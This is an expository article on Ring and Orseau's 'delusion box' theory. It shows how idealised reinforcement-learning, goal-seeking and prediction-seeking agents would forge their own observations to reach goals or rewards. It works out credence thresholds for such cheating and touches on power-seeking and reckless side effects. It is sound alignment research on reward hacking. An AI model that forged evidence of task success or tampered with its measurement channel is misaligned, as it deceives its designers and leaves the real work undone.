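# Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents and the manipulation of their own inputs

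## Universal agents and the option of altering their own inputs

Goal-seeking agents and prediction-seeking agents are idealised decision-makers in the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence. A goal-seeking agent gains utility once, when its observations first satisfy a goal. A prediction-seeking agent gains utility every time it correctly predicts its next observation. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such agents would do if they had unlimited computing power and could rewrite their observations before receiving them. They argued that both would feed themselves false observations and fail to do what their designers wanted. They argued the same of the more familiar reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal, but not of an agent that seeks knowledge.

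Mark Ring, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, of AgroParisTech in Paris, wrote a pair of papers for the fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held at Google's headquarters in California in August 2011. Both appear at the front of the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). The companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, concerns agents that can change their own code, while the delusion paper begins with agents that can change their own inputs. The pair won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. On the AGI Conference's *Prizes* page, the organisers credited the papers with narrowing the gap between the abstract theory of general intelligence and building systems and embedding them in the world.

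### The agent and its three equations

At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns an observation. The history, h, consists of all the actions and observations so far. The theory treats the environment as a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent does not know which program it faces. A program is consistent with the history if, given the actions in h, it outputs exactly the observations in h. The theory also covers environments that involve chance, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) represents as probability distributions over deterministic programs.

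Before the first step, the agent gives every program q a weight ρ(q), its prior probability that q is the true environment. It then learns by discarding programs that don't match what it observes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, gives a program |q| bits long the weight 2^(−|q|), so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI therefore favors simple explanations. Suppose three programs remain consistent with the history, one of 3 bits and two of 4 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If the short program outputs a 1 next and both longer programs output a 0, AIXI gives each observation a probability of one half.

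Two further ingredients determine what the agent pursues. The utility function u assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each history. The horizon function w(t, k) sets how much the agent cares, at the current step t, about utility that it will receive at step k. The agent chooses its next action by three equations, where ha means the history h followed by the action a, hao means the same followed by the observation o, and |h| is the number of steps in h:

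(1) next action = the action a with the highest vₜ(ha)

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Equation (1) selects the action with the highest value. Equation (2) gives that value as an average over every observation that might follow, weighted by its probability under the prior and the history. Equation (3) gives the value of a history as the utility at that step, multiplied by its weight, plus the value of the best next action. Since (2) and (3) refer to each other, the calculation expands into a tree of possible futures in which the agent expects to take the highest-valued action at every later step.

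A small example shows what the recursion adds. With one step to go, action A yields utility 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while action B yields 0.6 for certain, so the agent takes A. Now add a second step, in which the agent must choose between two doors, one leading to utility 1 and the other to 0. If B also reveals the right door, its expected utility is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, while A's is only 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the agent takes B. Without any programmed curiosity, the agent gathers information when it expects this to increase its total utility, and not otherwise.

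The horizon function w can take many forms. Ring and Orseau give the reinforcement-learning agent a flat one, where w is 1 for utility up to a fixed number m of steps ahead and 0 beyond. The companion paper requires the weights of any horizon function to have a finite sum, since otherwise two futures could both have infinite value and the agent could not rank them.

No computer can run a universal agent, because the agent would have to consider every program, including those that never halt. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no procedure can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on its choices. However, a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best value is limit computable. Ring and Orseau study incomputable agents because only these are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that guarantee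 helps in working out the theoretical limits of computable agents. The idealisation also helps in studying false inputs. If an agent that reasons without error or limit still deceives itself, the cause must be what it maximises rather than poor reasoning, and greater intelligence will not fix the problem.

### The delusion box

In all three equations, the utility function takes a history as its argument, and a history contains only actions and observations, not the state of the world. This normally makes little difference, because observations depend on the world and the agent can improve them only by improving the world. But an agent that can alter its observations directly can improve them without improving the world.

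Ring and Orseau give the example of a designer who wants a robot to explore and might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot will soon learn to drive in circles, which does both perfectly. They say that any agent in the real world has considerable control over its immediate surroundings, including the channel through which it receives information. They call any mechanism that lets the agent modify its inputs directly a delusion box.

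The exact construction splits the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ. The box applies a function d, from observations to observations, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent's action consists of a program for the box to run as d at that step and an ordinary action on the inner environment. At the start, d is the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged, so the agent begins with accurate information. The inner environment cannot read the program in the box, a simplification Ring and Orseau make to stress how much control the agent has over what is nearest to it.

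A physical example would be a robot whose camera feeds through a programmable filter. The filter may change the picture of the room before passing it on, and the robot's software can rewrite the filter as easily as it can move an arm.

The three equations do not need to change when the box is added. The inner environment and the box together form one larger environment, which is a program like any other, so the prior already gives it some weight. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. It has to learn from experience that certain actions change only what it sees.

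The delusion box is also a first step away from the usual model, in which an agent is separate from the world and exchanges messages with it. Orseau told Muehlhauser, in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that this model is dualist, since any real program will run on a computer that is part of the world. The delusion box lets the agent alter its own inputs, but the agent's reasoning still happens outside the world, where nothing can tamper with it.

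Hibbard calls it self-delusion when an agent uses the box to deliberately alter its own observations, so as to maximise its utility function whatever the state of the environment. He treats the box as a formal version of wireheading, a word that goes back to James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Wireheading usually means seizing a reward, but the delusion box is more general because it can counterfeit any observation, so even an agent that receives no reward signal can have an incentive to use it.

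The suspicion that AIXI would seize control of its reward predates the delusion box. Hibbard notes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that Hutter himself had discussed agents that maximise reward by corrupting its source. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Delusion Box* entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau added a definition of the box precise enough to keep the same for agents with different utility functions, which makes it possible to ask whether each agent would use it.

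### The reinforcement-learning agent as the reference case

Each observation the reinforcement-learning agent receives has two components, a reward r between 0 and 1 and some other information about the environment. The agent's utility is the latest reward. AIXI is the special case of this agent with the prior 2^(−|q|). Because the reward is part of the observation, it passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to replace it with a constant 1. No course of action in the inner environment can yield more reward than that, and most will yield less.

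The agent is not certain that it has a box, however, and Ring and Orseau work out how confident it must be. Write P for its credence that the box exists and r for the average reward that it expects per step without using the box. If it tries to use the box, it obtains 1 per step in the case where the box exists, so the attempt is worth at least P, even if one counts the other case as worth nothing. If it does without, it obtains r where the box exists and at most 1 where it does not, so this course is worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The attempt is certainly the better choice once

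P > P·r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that averages half the maximum reward will therefore use the box by the time its credence passes 2/3. The threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for an agent that averages 0.9, and 1/2 for an agent that receives no reward. It approaches 1 as r does, because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has little to gain from using the box. The companion paper derives the same fraction for an agent offered permanent maximum reward in return for a change to its own code.

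The phrase "no later than" matters because both estimates in the calculation are biased against the box. They assume that a failed attempt leaves the agent with no reward from then on, and that a world without a box gives full reward. The threshold is far lower in a more ordinary case, where an agent whose attempt fails loses the reward of a single step, sees that nothing has changed, and resumes what it was doing. Over a horizon of 100 steps, with r = 0.9, success brings a gain of 100 × 0.1 = 10 and failure a loss of 0.9. The attempt is then worthwhile once P exceeds 0.9/10.9, or about 0.08. An agent that already receives high reward and has a long horizon might therefore try the box on quite weak evidence, provided that trying is safe.

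The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only the reward component of each observation and can leave the rest intact. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour with human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike the human, keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no separate reward component to forge, so they must overwrite the observations themselves. Hibbard observes that the argument holds for any prior, not just AIXI's, which favours short programs, as long as the agent's credence in the box rises high enough.

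Holding the agent's decisions to a stricter standard would not help either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Ring and Orseau remark that it too would use the box. It could prove that this is an improvement because forging its inputs does increase the reward it receives.

### Whether the agent ever comes to believe in the box

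Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" and keep the words theorem and proof for more rigorous work, though they say they give proofs where they can. Hibbard agrees that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". In the reinforcement-learning case, the algebra is sound and elementary. The informal part is an assumption, which Ring and Orseau put in a footnote, that the agent has already explored its environment and that its credence in the box is as high as the argument requires.

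Ring and Orseau write that they expect their learning agents to converge in the long run on the behaviour of agents that know the true environment, "as for AIXI". But an earlier result of Orseau's, which the footnote cites for its proof technique, shows that this expectation does not hold in general. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proves that AIXI can in a certain sense fall short of optimal behaviour, and extends the finding to any agent of the same type with a fixed prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that this happens because AIXI eventually stops exploring. AIXI gathers information only when it expects to gain from it, as in the example of the two doors. At some point it judges that no further experiment is worthwhile, and if that judgement is wrong, it never finds out.

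For a related proof, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which an agent can miss a valuable option. The action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. The action "down" gives nothing until the agent has chosen it many times in a row, after which it gives 1 forever. An agent that tries "down" only occasionally never sees it give any reward, so it settles for 1/2 when a patient policy would have been worth at least 3/4. A delusion box that takes long practice to operate has the same structure. Each failed attempt loses reward, and an agent that gives up early will keep working in the inner environment because it never learned of the alternative.

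An agent's prior can also keep it from ever trying to alter its inputs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that AIXI learns to predict the value of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it hasn't tried. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. As long as the agent follows the policy, it never observes any evidence against this environment. With their parameter ε set to 0.1, the agent's belief in this environment stays at 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the expected value of any deviation is at most about 0.09. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value of more than 0.1 from doing so.

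A designer's approved policy can include leaving the delusion box on the identity function. There is therefore a universal prior, meaning one that gives every computable environment some weight, under which a reinforcement-learning agent never touches the box as long as its ordinary work goes tolerably well. This offers little reassurance, because the prior is deliberately contrived and a designer who could write it would already need to have specified the whole policy. But its existence does refute the unconditional reading of Ring and Orseau's statement that every reinforcement-learning agent with a box will use it.

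The conditional reading survives, and there is reason to think its condition will often hold. An agent that knows its environment from the start has a credence of 1, which exceeds 1/(2 − r) for every r below 1, so the argument does not need the exploration premise for this agent. A learning agent may not need to experiment with the box either, because whether it meets the threshold depends only on its credence, which can come from indirect evidence. For example, a robot that has read the manual for its own camera has good reason to believe that it could rewrite the filter, even if it has never tried. Ring and Orseau's remark about control over one's near surroundings suggests that any capable agent outside a sealed laboratory would have plenty of such evidence. This seems right, but it is an observation about the physical world and not part of the formal argument.

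A designer can also fix AIXI's failure to explore by forcing the agent to explore. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent much like AIXI with an added exploration component, and prove that in every deterministic computable environment its value, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable. The proof covers geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. For some other horizon functions, they show that no such agent exists. For the agent they describe, the premise about belief is unnecessary. Suppose that the box stays available for good and that the inner environment never gives a reward above 0.5. The best achievable reward is then 1 at every step, and only the box provides it, so an agent whose average value approaches the best achievable must end up using the box nearly all the time.

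Exploring that much is also dangerous for the agent. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent trapped in a state it cannot escape counts as optimal under their definition, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, will with probability 1 be either destroyed or incapacitated. Under that assumption, an agent that explores enough to be sure of finding any delusion box is also sure to try something that destroys or incapacitates it.

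## The agent that wants to reach a goal once

The reinforcement-learning agent is obviously vulnerable because it can alter the channel through which its utility arrives. The goal-seeking agent's designers write the goal into its utility function instead of giving it a reward, and the agent works out from its observations whether it has reached the goal. Ring and Orseau argue that it will still use the delusion box.

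### A goal that depends only on observations

Ring and Orseau define the agent's utility function as u(h) = g(o₁, …, o_|h|), where g equals 1 at the step when the observations first satisfy the goal and 0 at every other step. The agent can reach the goal at most once, so the utilities along any history sum to at most 1. The horizon function is w(t, j) = 2^(t−j), where t is the current step and j is the step at which the utility arrives. Each step of delay therefore halves the value of success, so reaching the goal now is worth about a thousand times as much as reaching it ten steps from now.

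The utility function g depends only on the agent's observations, although in the general theory a utility function can also depend on the agent's actions.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to room 12. Its designers cannot write "the parcel is in room 12" into g, because g cannot take parcels or rooms as input. Instead, they define g to equal 1 when the camera has shown, in this order, the number 12 on a door, the door open and a signed receipt. Ordinarily, the robot can get these images only by delivering the parcel.

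Some writers expected that giving an agent its own utility function would improve on reward. Heinisch's 2012 LessWrong post, *Universal agents and utility functions*, compared AIXI to someone trying to raise the bars on a screen without connecting them to anything in the environment. Heinisch proposed replacing the rewards with a utility function on histories. This is harder for designers, who must know in advance what they value, but Heinisch called it strictly safer because a designer can always recover the reward system by defining utility as the sum of the rewards. That argument shows only that the best utility function is at least as safe as a reward. A particular utility function can still be unsafe, as the goal-seeking agent's is. A commenter on the post objected that the machine has only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

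### The argument that it will use the box

After a history h, let k be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let ℓ be the number of steps that honest work would take. For the robot, k is 3. If the walk to room 12 takes seven steps before the first of the three images, ℓ is 10. ℓ can never be less than k, because honest work must also end in a string that satisfies g.

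The agent can program the box to output the shortest satisfying string, and g equals 1 for a forged string just as it does for a genuine one. If the box exists, the agent reaches its goal in k steps, which is worth 2^(−k). With credence P that the box exists, the attempt is worth at least P · 2^(−k), even if one counts a failed attempt as worth nothing. Honest work takes ℓ steps whether or not there is a box, so it is worth at most 2^(−ℓ). The attempt is certainly better once

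P · 2^(−k) > 2^(−ℓ), which rearranges to P > 2^(k−ℓ).

(Under the definition of w, a string of k observations actually ends k − 1 steps after the current one, so both values should be twice as large. The factor cancels and the threshold stays the same.)

The robot's threshold is 2^(3−10), or 1/128, so it will forge the delivery if it gives the box a probability of at least 0.8 percent. If honest work took only three steps, the threshold would be 1, and the robot would gain nothing from the box. Ring and Orseau call the condition "easily satisfiable" as soon as k is smaller than ℓ.

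Every additional step of honest work halves the threshold. For a 20-step delivery, the robot needs a credence of only 1 in 131,072, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent's threshold never falls below 1/2. Designers would most like to delegate long tasks, and these are the tasks on which the goal-seeking agent needs the least evidence before it cheats.

The low threshold also weakens the objection that an agent may stop exploring before it comes to believe in the box. AIXI's prior halves a world's weight for each additional bit in its description, and the horizon function halves the value of success for each additional step, so saving one step makes up for one additional bit. Suppose two worlds remain possible, and the one with a working box takes 20 more bits to describe. A goal-seeking agent with AIXI's prior will try the box without any evidence for it if the box would save at least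 21 steps. A designer could still prevent this with a prior that gives worlds with a box even less weight, but that prior would be as contrived as Leike and Hutter's.

The same arithmetic applies to every other unlikely shortcut. If honest work takes 100 steps, any trick that might satisfy the goal in one step is worth trying at a credence of 2^(−99). An agent with a long task will therefore start by trying unlikely shortcuts, including the box. Much of the force of Ring and Orseau's result comes from how steeply the agent discounts the future, not from anything peculiar to the box.

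### Testing the premises

One part of the argument needs correcting. Equation (3) assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on, so the value of leaving the box alone at this step includes the option of using it at the next. With P = 1/2 and k = 3, that option is worth at least 1/32, while honest work over ten steps is worth 1/1024. The bound of 2^(−ℓ) therefore holds only if "without the box" means never using it. The conclusion still holds, because postponing the same attempt by a step halves its value. An agent that intends to use the box will do so at once unless waiting a step would more than double its chance of success.

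Ring and Orseau also count a failed attempt as worth nothing. In practice, a robot that failed to forge the delivery could still make it. Suppose that the failed attempt takes the full three steps and that the robot then starts the honest delivery, finishing after 13. The attempt is now better when

P · 2^(−3) + (1 − P) · 2^(−13) > 2^(−10),

which gives P > 7/1023, or about 0.0068. The general threshold is (2^k − 1)/(2^ℓ − 1). The robot may also notice after one step that the image it programmed has not appeared. It then loses only that step, and its threshold is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The table gives the credence above which an attempt pays, for a goal with k = 3.

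| Steps of honest work (ℓ) | A failed attempt leaves nothing | Failure costs three steps | Failure costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0068 | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000067 | 0.0000038 |

These corrections are small, and they all favour trying the box. In the formal construction, trying it may not even delay the robot, because each action contains both a program for the box and an ordinary action on the inner environment. The robot can send the forging program and keep walking. If there is no box and the program has no other effect, the camera still works and the robot arrives on time. Any credence above 0 that the box exists is then enough to justify trying, provided that k is smaller than ℓ.

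The assumption that honest work takes a known number of steps matters more, and relaxing it can favour honest work. Suppose that the delivery takes either 4 steps or 16, with equal probability. The average is still 10, but the agent values speed so highly that nearly all of the expected value comes from the chance of a 4-step delivery. The expected value is about 1/32, the same as for a certain delivery in 5 steps, so the threshold rises from 1/128 to 1/4. A designer who used the average duration for ℓ in the formula would therefore overestimate how readily the agent cheats.

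Honest work may also fail. If it succeeds with probability s, the threshold becomes s · 2^(k−ℓ). The original formula seems to suggest a remedy, which is to make the goal require as many observations as the honest work takes. For example, the designers could require a photograph from each of the ten stages of the robot's route, so that forging the delivery takes as long as making it. With k = ℓ, the original formula gives a threshold of 1, but the corrected one gives s. A robot that expects to complete 60 percent of its deliveries will therefore forge them once it considers the box more than 60 percent likely to exist.

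Finally, the agent must know which observations to forge. A universal agent has unlimited computing power, so it can search every possible string for the shortest one for which g equals 1. A physical robot would have to compose images that pass its own test, and for some tests this might take longer than walking to room 12. The reinforcement-learning agent does not face this problem, since it only has to write down the number 1.

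### What the preference for speed contributes

Ring and Orseau say only that they chose the horizon function to favour shorter histories. A weaker preference for speed would change the result considerably. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent instead of 50. For the same delivery, the original argument then gives a threshold of 0.99^7, or about 0.93, and the version in which the robot can fall back on honest work gives 0.29. As the preference for speed weakens further, this second threshold approaches k/ℓ, or 0.3, because a very patient robot minimises its expected time. The attempt always takes three steps and avoids ten if it works, so it reduces the expected time when P exceeds 3/10.

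If the agent has no preference for speed, it doesn't care which option it tries first. Suppose that honest work succeeds with probability 0.8 and that the box independently exists with probability 0.5. The robot can try both, in either order, and it fails only if both fail. It therefore reaches its goal with probability 0.9, compared with 0.8 for honest work alone. The patient robot may well begin by walking to room 12, but if it finds the door locked, it will try the box.

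Removing the preference for speed also means that the agent can put off the task forever. If success on step 1,000 is worth as much as success now, the agent has no reason to start now, and the same is true at every later step. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, describes a similar case, in which an agent chooses between actions *a* and *b* at each step, and its utility is 1 − 1/n if it first chooses *b* at step n. Waiting another step would always give slightly more utility, so the agent chooses *a* forever and gets none.

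Mennen rules out such cases by requiring that when action sequences converge to a limit, their utilities converge to the utility of that limit. The undiscounted goal-seeking agent violates this condition. Plans that reach the goal later and later converge to a plan that never reaches it, yet each of them is worth 1 and the limit is worth 0. Halving the value of success with each step of delay satisfies the condition, because late success is then worth almost nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) likewise proves that an optimal policy exists for utility functions that are continuous in this sense, and notes that optimal policies are often undefined for goals that depend on the infinite future. A designer who dislikes the low threshold therefore can't simply remove the preference for speed, because the agent may then have no optimal policy.

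A fixed deadline would be a better substitute. Suppose success within the next 12 steps is worth 1 and later success is worth 0. If a failed attempt at forging takes three steps, the robot has time to try the box or to make the ten-step delivery, but not both. It will choose whichever is more likely to succeed, so if the delivery succeeds 80 percent of the time, the robot will try the box only when its credence that the box will work exceeds 0.8. Ring and Orseau do not discuss deadlines. This one works only if the designers know quite precisely how long the job takes.

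### After the goal

Once g has equalled 1, it can never equal 1 again. Every later history therefore has utility 0 and every later action has value 0, whether the agent delivered the parcel or forged the images. The utility function no longer gives the agent a basis for choosing between actions.

The agent continues to act, however, because equation (1) still selects an action. Ring and Orseau specify in a footnote that the agent breaks ties in alphabetical order, so the robot will forever repeat whichever action comes first in its list. If that action is "advance", it will drive into the wall of the corridor and keep pushing. A sensible designer would put a harmless action first, such as standing still with the box on the identity function, which has no drawback.

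The arrangement is fragile, though, because any other source of utility would break the tie. Suppose the designers also included a tiny bonus for saving electricity, too small to affect how the robot delivers parcels. After the delivery, the bonus would be the only thing left to maximise, and a universal agent would pursue it with all its intelligence.

Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids "constant use" of the box. This overstates the case against the goal-seeking agent, which needs the box only for the k steps it takes to play the forged string. As they point out, the agent is blind during those steps. The robot with the parcel is blind for three steps and then has no reason to keep the box running.

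Other goals would stop the agent from observing its environment for much longer. Suppose a heating controller reaches its goal when the thermometer has shown 20 degrees for 1,000 steps in a row. If the room takes five steps to warm up, actually heating it takes 1,005 steps and the forged string takes 1,000, so the threshold is 1/32. The long wait hardly deters the agent from cheating, because the threshold depends only on the difference between k and ℓ. But once the agent cheats, it must keep the box running for 1,000 steps, during which it learns nothing about the room.

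The agent knows for certain when it has reached its goal, because g depends on observations and the agent remembers them all. If its goal concerned the world itself, it could never be quite sure and might keep checking forever.

### Whether "once" makes the agent safer

A reinforcement-learning agent can always obtain more reward in the future, so it always has something to protect. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at the expense of its creators, whatever form of reward they gave it. The goal-seeking agent can only ever obtain one unit of utility. Once it has that unit, it gains nothing from guarding the box or preventing people from switching it off. If it forges the delivery in three steps, it has a stake in the world for only those three steps. This assumes that nothing threatens the agent's code before it has finished.

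The robot's strong preference for speed further limits the precautions it will take. A precaution that postpones success by one step halves the value of success, so the robot will take it only if it more than doubles the probability of success. A robot that expects to succeed with a probability above 1/2 will never take such a precaution, because no probability exceeds 1. It won't delay success by even one step to gather resources or keep people out of its way.

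But this haste is dangerous. The robot will choose a three-step plan that works 51 percent of the time over a four-step plan that always works. It will also skip checks that take extra time, whether they would protect bystanders or its own success. Because g doesn't count side effects, the robot will break through a glass door if that is the quickest route to room 12.

A more patient agent would be less reckless but more inclined to secure its position. If each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1 percent, the robot will take up to ten extra steps to raise its chance of success from 0.9 to 1. If delay doesn't reduce the value at all, the robot will take any number of steps for any improvement, and there is nearly always some further improvement to make. The designers therefore face a trade-off, because a strong preference for speed leads the agent to forge its goal on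 very slight evidence, and a weak one gives it reason to accumulate power before it acts.

Another problem is that the agent that stops soonest has done no work. The forging robot is safe because it stands in the corridor with the parcel undelivered. If the designers restart it with an empty history, it will forge the delivery again. Much of what people want from a machine also does not end at a particular moment. Hibbard (2014) prefers to evaluate utility at every step, which makes the agent's existence a continuing process instead of a single episode with a final goal. He argues that this matches the lives of the people the agent would serve.

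Wanting to reach a goal only once limits how long the agent has something to gain, but not what it will do in that time. That time limit would be valuable in an agent that could be relied on to do the work first, but in an agent with a delusion box it mostly makes the failure brief.

### Whether the agent has made a mistake

The forging robot has made no mistake by the standard of its own utility function. Its goal was to obtain a certain string of observations, and it did so by the fastest route. Ring and Orseau write that from its own perspective the agent is "just doing its job". Heinisch similarly remarks that one would hardly blame agents that get at their reward through a side channel, since people try to game systems all the time.

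The word "delusion" is also misleading, because the robot need not believe anything false. The history contains its actions as well as its observations, and its actions include the program it sent to the box. If it has learned what such programs do, it knows that the signed receipt came from its own program and that the parcel is still in its hands. The robot uses this knowledge to predict what will happen next, but the knowledge does not affect g, which is computed from the observations alone.

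Whether the forgery counts as a failure depends on what somebody wanted. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, describes an AI that is rewarded when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the AI is doing what they wanted. Armstrong concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, only wireheading relative to some desired goal. Similarly, if the robot's designers had built it to find out whether someone could fake its camera images, the forged delivery would be a success.

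Armstrong's later post *Defining AI wireheading* turns this into a definition. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards an implicit goal, it manipulates a narrow channel intended to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. The goal-seeking agent with a box fits this definition well, because the implicit goal is the delivery, the channel is the camera feed, and the forged images stop the feed from showing whether the box has been delivered.

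Wireheading requires a narrow channel, which distinguishes it from other ways of failing to do what was intended. Armstrong imagines an AI that is supposed to raise the air pressure. If it builds small pressurised domes around the world's barometers, it is wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible, but it has really raised the pressure. There is no sharp boundary between the two cases, because the domes could grow until they merged into one dome around the planet. There is no boundary in the goal-seeking agent's utility function either. The robot could photograph a door with a 12 painted on it or forge a signature on paper, and g would equal 1 in either case, so the robot prefers the box only because it is quicker.

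For some goals, an agent cannot fake success by manipulating its observations. Suppose g equals 1 when the observations spell out a valid proof of some theorem. The shortest string that satisfies g is then the shortest proof, and an agent that programs the box to display it has found a real proof. Its designers can read the proof in the program that the agent sent to the box. Self-delusion is harmful only when the observations are evidence for something else that the designers care about, as the receipt is evidence for the delivery.

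The goal-seeking agent differs from a human addict, to whom it is often compared, because it has a single utility function and no other standard by which it could be making a mistake. A person can have conflicting desires, and so can be making a mistake by some of their own standards. In a comment on Armstrong's first post, Gordon Seidoh Worley argued that for a heroin user, taking the drug doesn't feel like wireheading but like getting what one wants. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts can at other moments prefer not to have the drug, and that he himself had read the news when he did not want to before, during or after. An agent with goals about the external world would also be different from the goal-seeking agent. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* suggests that such an agent might see that faking its inputs would leave those goals less satisfied.

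If the mistake lies in g, the designers might try to correct g. Hibbard says we should expect the reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents to delude themselves because their utility functions exclude actions. Suppose that g took actions into account and equalled 1 only if every program the robot had sent to the box was the identity function. The forged string would then be worthless, but the robot could still use ordinary arm movements to hold three photographs in front of its camera. Mennen considers utility functions of this kind and grants that they can punish actions that look like wireheading. But the agent would exploit any flaw in the prohibition, so the prohibition would have to be perfect.

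## The agent that wants to predict its next input

Unlike the goal-seeking agent, which can gain utility only once, the prediction-seeking agent gains utility every time it guesses its next observation correctly. Its designers don't have to specify a goal or supply a reward. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the delusion box to give itself observations that are easy to guess, although its designers might hope that it will study the world to forecast it.

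### Utility for a correct guess

After a history h and an action a, the agent guesses the observation that has the highest probability under its prior, ρ(o | ha). Its utility function is

u(hao) = 1 if o is the observation it guessed, and 0 otherwise.

The agent uses the same flat horizon function as the reinforcement-learning agent, so it maximises the number of correct guesses it expects to make in the next m steps.

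Suppose the agent receives pictures from a camera above a road junction and has to guess each picture before it arrives. Its designers want it to forecast the traffic. The pictures first pass through a filter that the agent can program, which serves as the delusion box. If the agent programs the filter to output only black pictures, it can guess "black" every time and be right.

Published definitions of this agent differ over which observation the utility function scores. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* sets u(h) to 1 when the agent correctly predicts the observation after h. The utility of h then depends on an observation that h does not contain, although the theory defines utility as a function of the history alone. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* instead compare the last observation in h with the guess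 the agent would have made just before it. This second version is cleaner because anyone who has h and the prior can compute u(h), as equation (3) requires.

The agent estimates its chance of guessing the next input correctly as the highest of the probabilities ρ(o | ha). With a horizon of one step, it would therefore choose the action that left it most certain of what it would see. With a longer horizon, it may accept worse predictions at first in order to learn. Suppose it now guesses correctly 90 percent of the time. Turning the camera towards the traffic lights would lower this to 50 percent for one step but teach it enough to be right at every later step. It would expect 0.4 fewer correct guesses at the first step and 0.1 more at each later step, so turning the camera increases the expected total if the horizon includes more than four later steps.

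Ring and Orseau also define a version of each agent that knows the true environment from the start. They replace the prior with the true environment in equation (2), which computes what will follow each action. But the prediction-seeking agent's utility function also contains the prior, and they leave it unchanged there. The informed agent therefore knows what it will observe but scores the guesses of a predictor that still uses the prior, so it chooses actions whose results that predictor will guess correctly.

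Ring and Orseau do not explain this choice, but in a deterministic world the alternative would give every action the same value, because a predictor that knew the truth would be right at every step whatever the agent did. Keeping the prior also gives the informed agent and the learning agent the same utility function, so one can ask whether the learner comes to behave as well as the informed agent.

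### Solomonoff induction and its mistakes

As an example of how the agent might predict, Ring and Orseau suggest Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s as a general method for continuing any sequence. It rests on a prior M. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define M(x) as the probability that a universal computer produces output beginning with x when its program consists of random bits. A particular program p, |p| bits long, comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

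M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that o follows x is M(xo)/M(x). AIXI's prior weights programs in the same way, but its programs also take the agent's actions as input.

In a deterministic world, this method makes only a limited number of mistakes. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a short proof. When the predictor guesses wrongly, its guess had at least as high a probability as the true observation, so the true observation had a probability of at most 1/2. The programs that predicted something else now drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below ρ(q), the weight of the true program q, because q never drops out. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

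log₂(1/ρ(q)).

With AIXI's prior, this bound is the length of the true program in bits. In a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. Some cases reach the bound. If eight equally likely worlds each produce a different three-bit string, then in one of them the predictor guesses wrong at every step and makes three mistakes, which is log₂ 8.

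But the limit is often far higher than the number of mistakes the predictor actually makes. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The limit allows a million mistakes, but the predictor makes only a few more once it has seen the picture.

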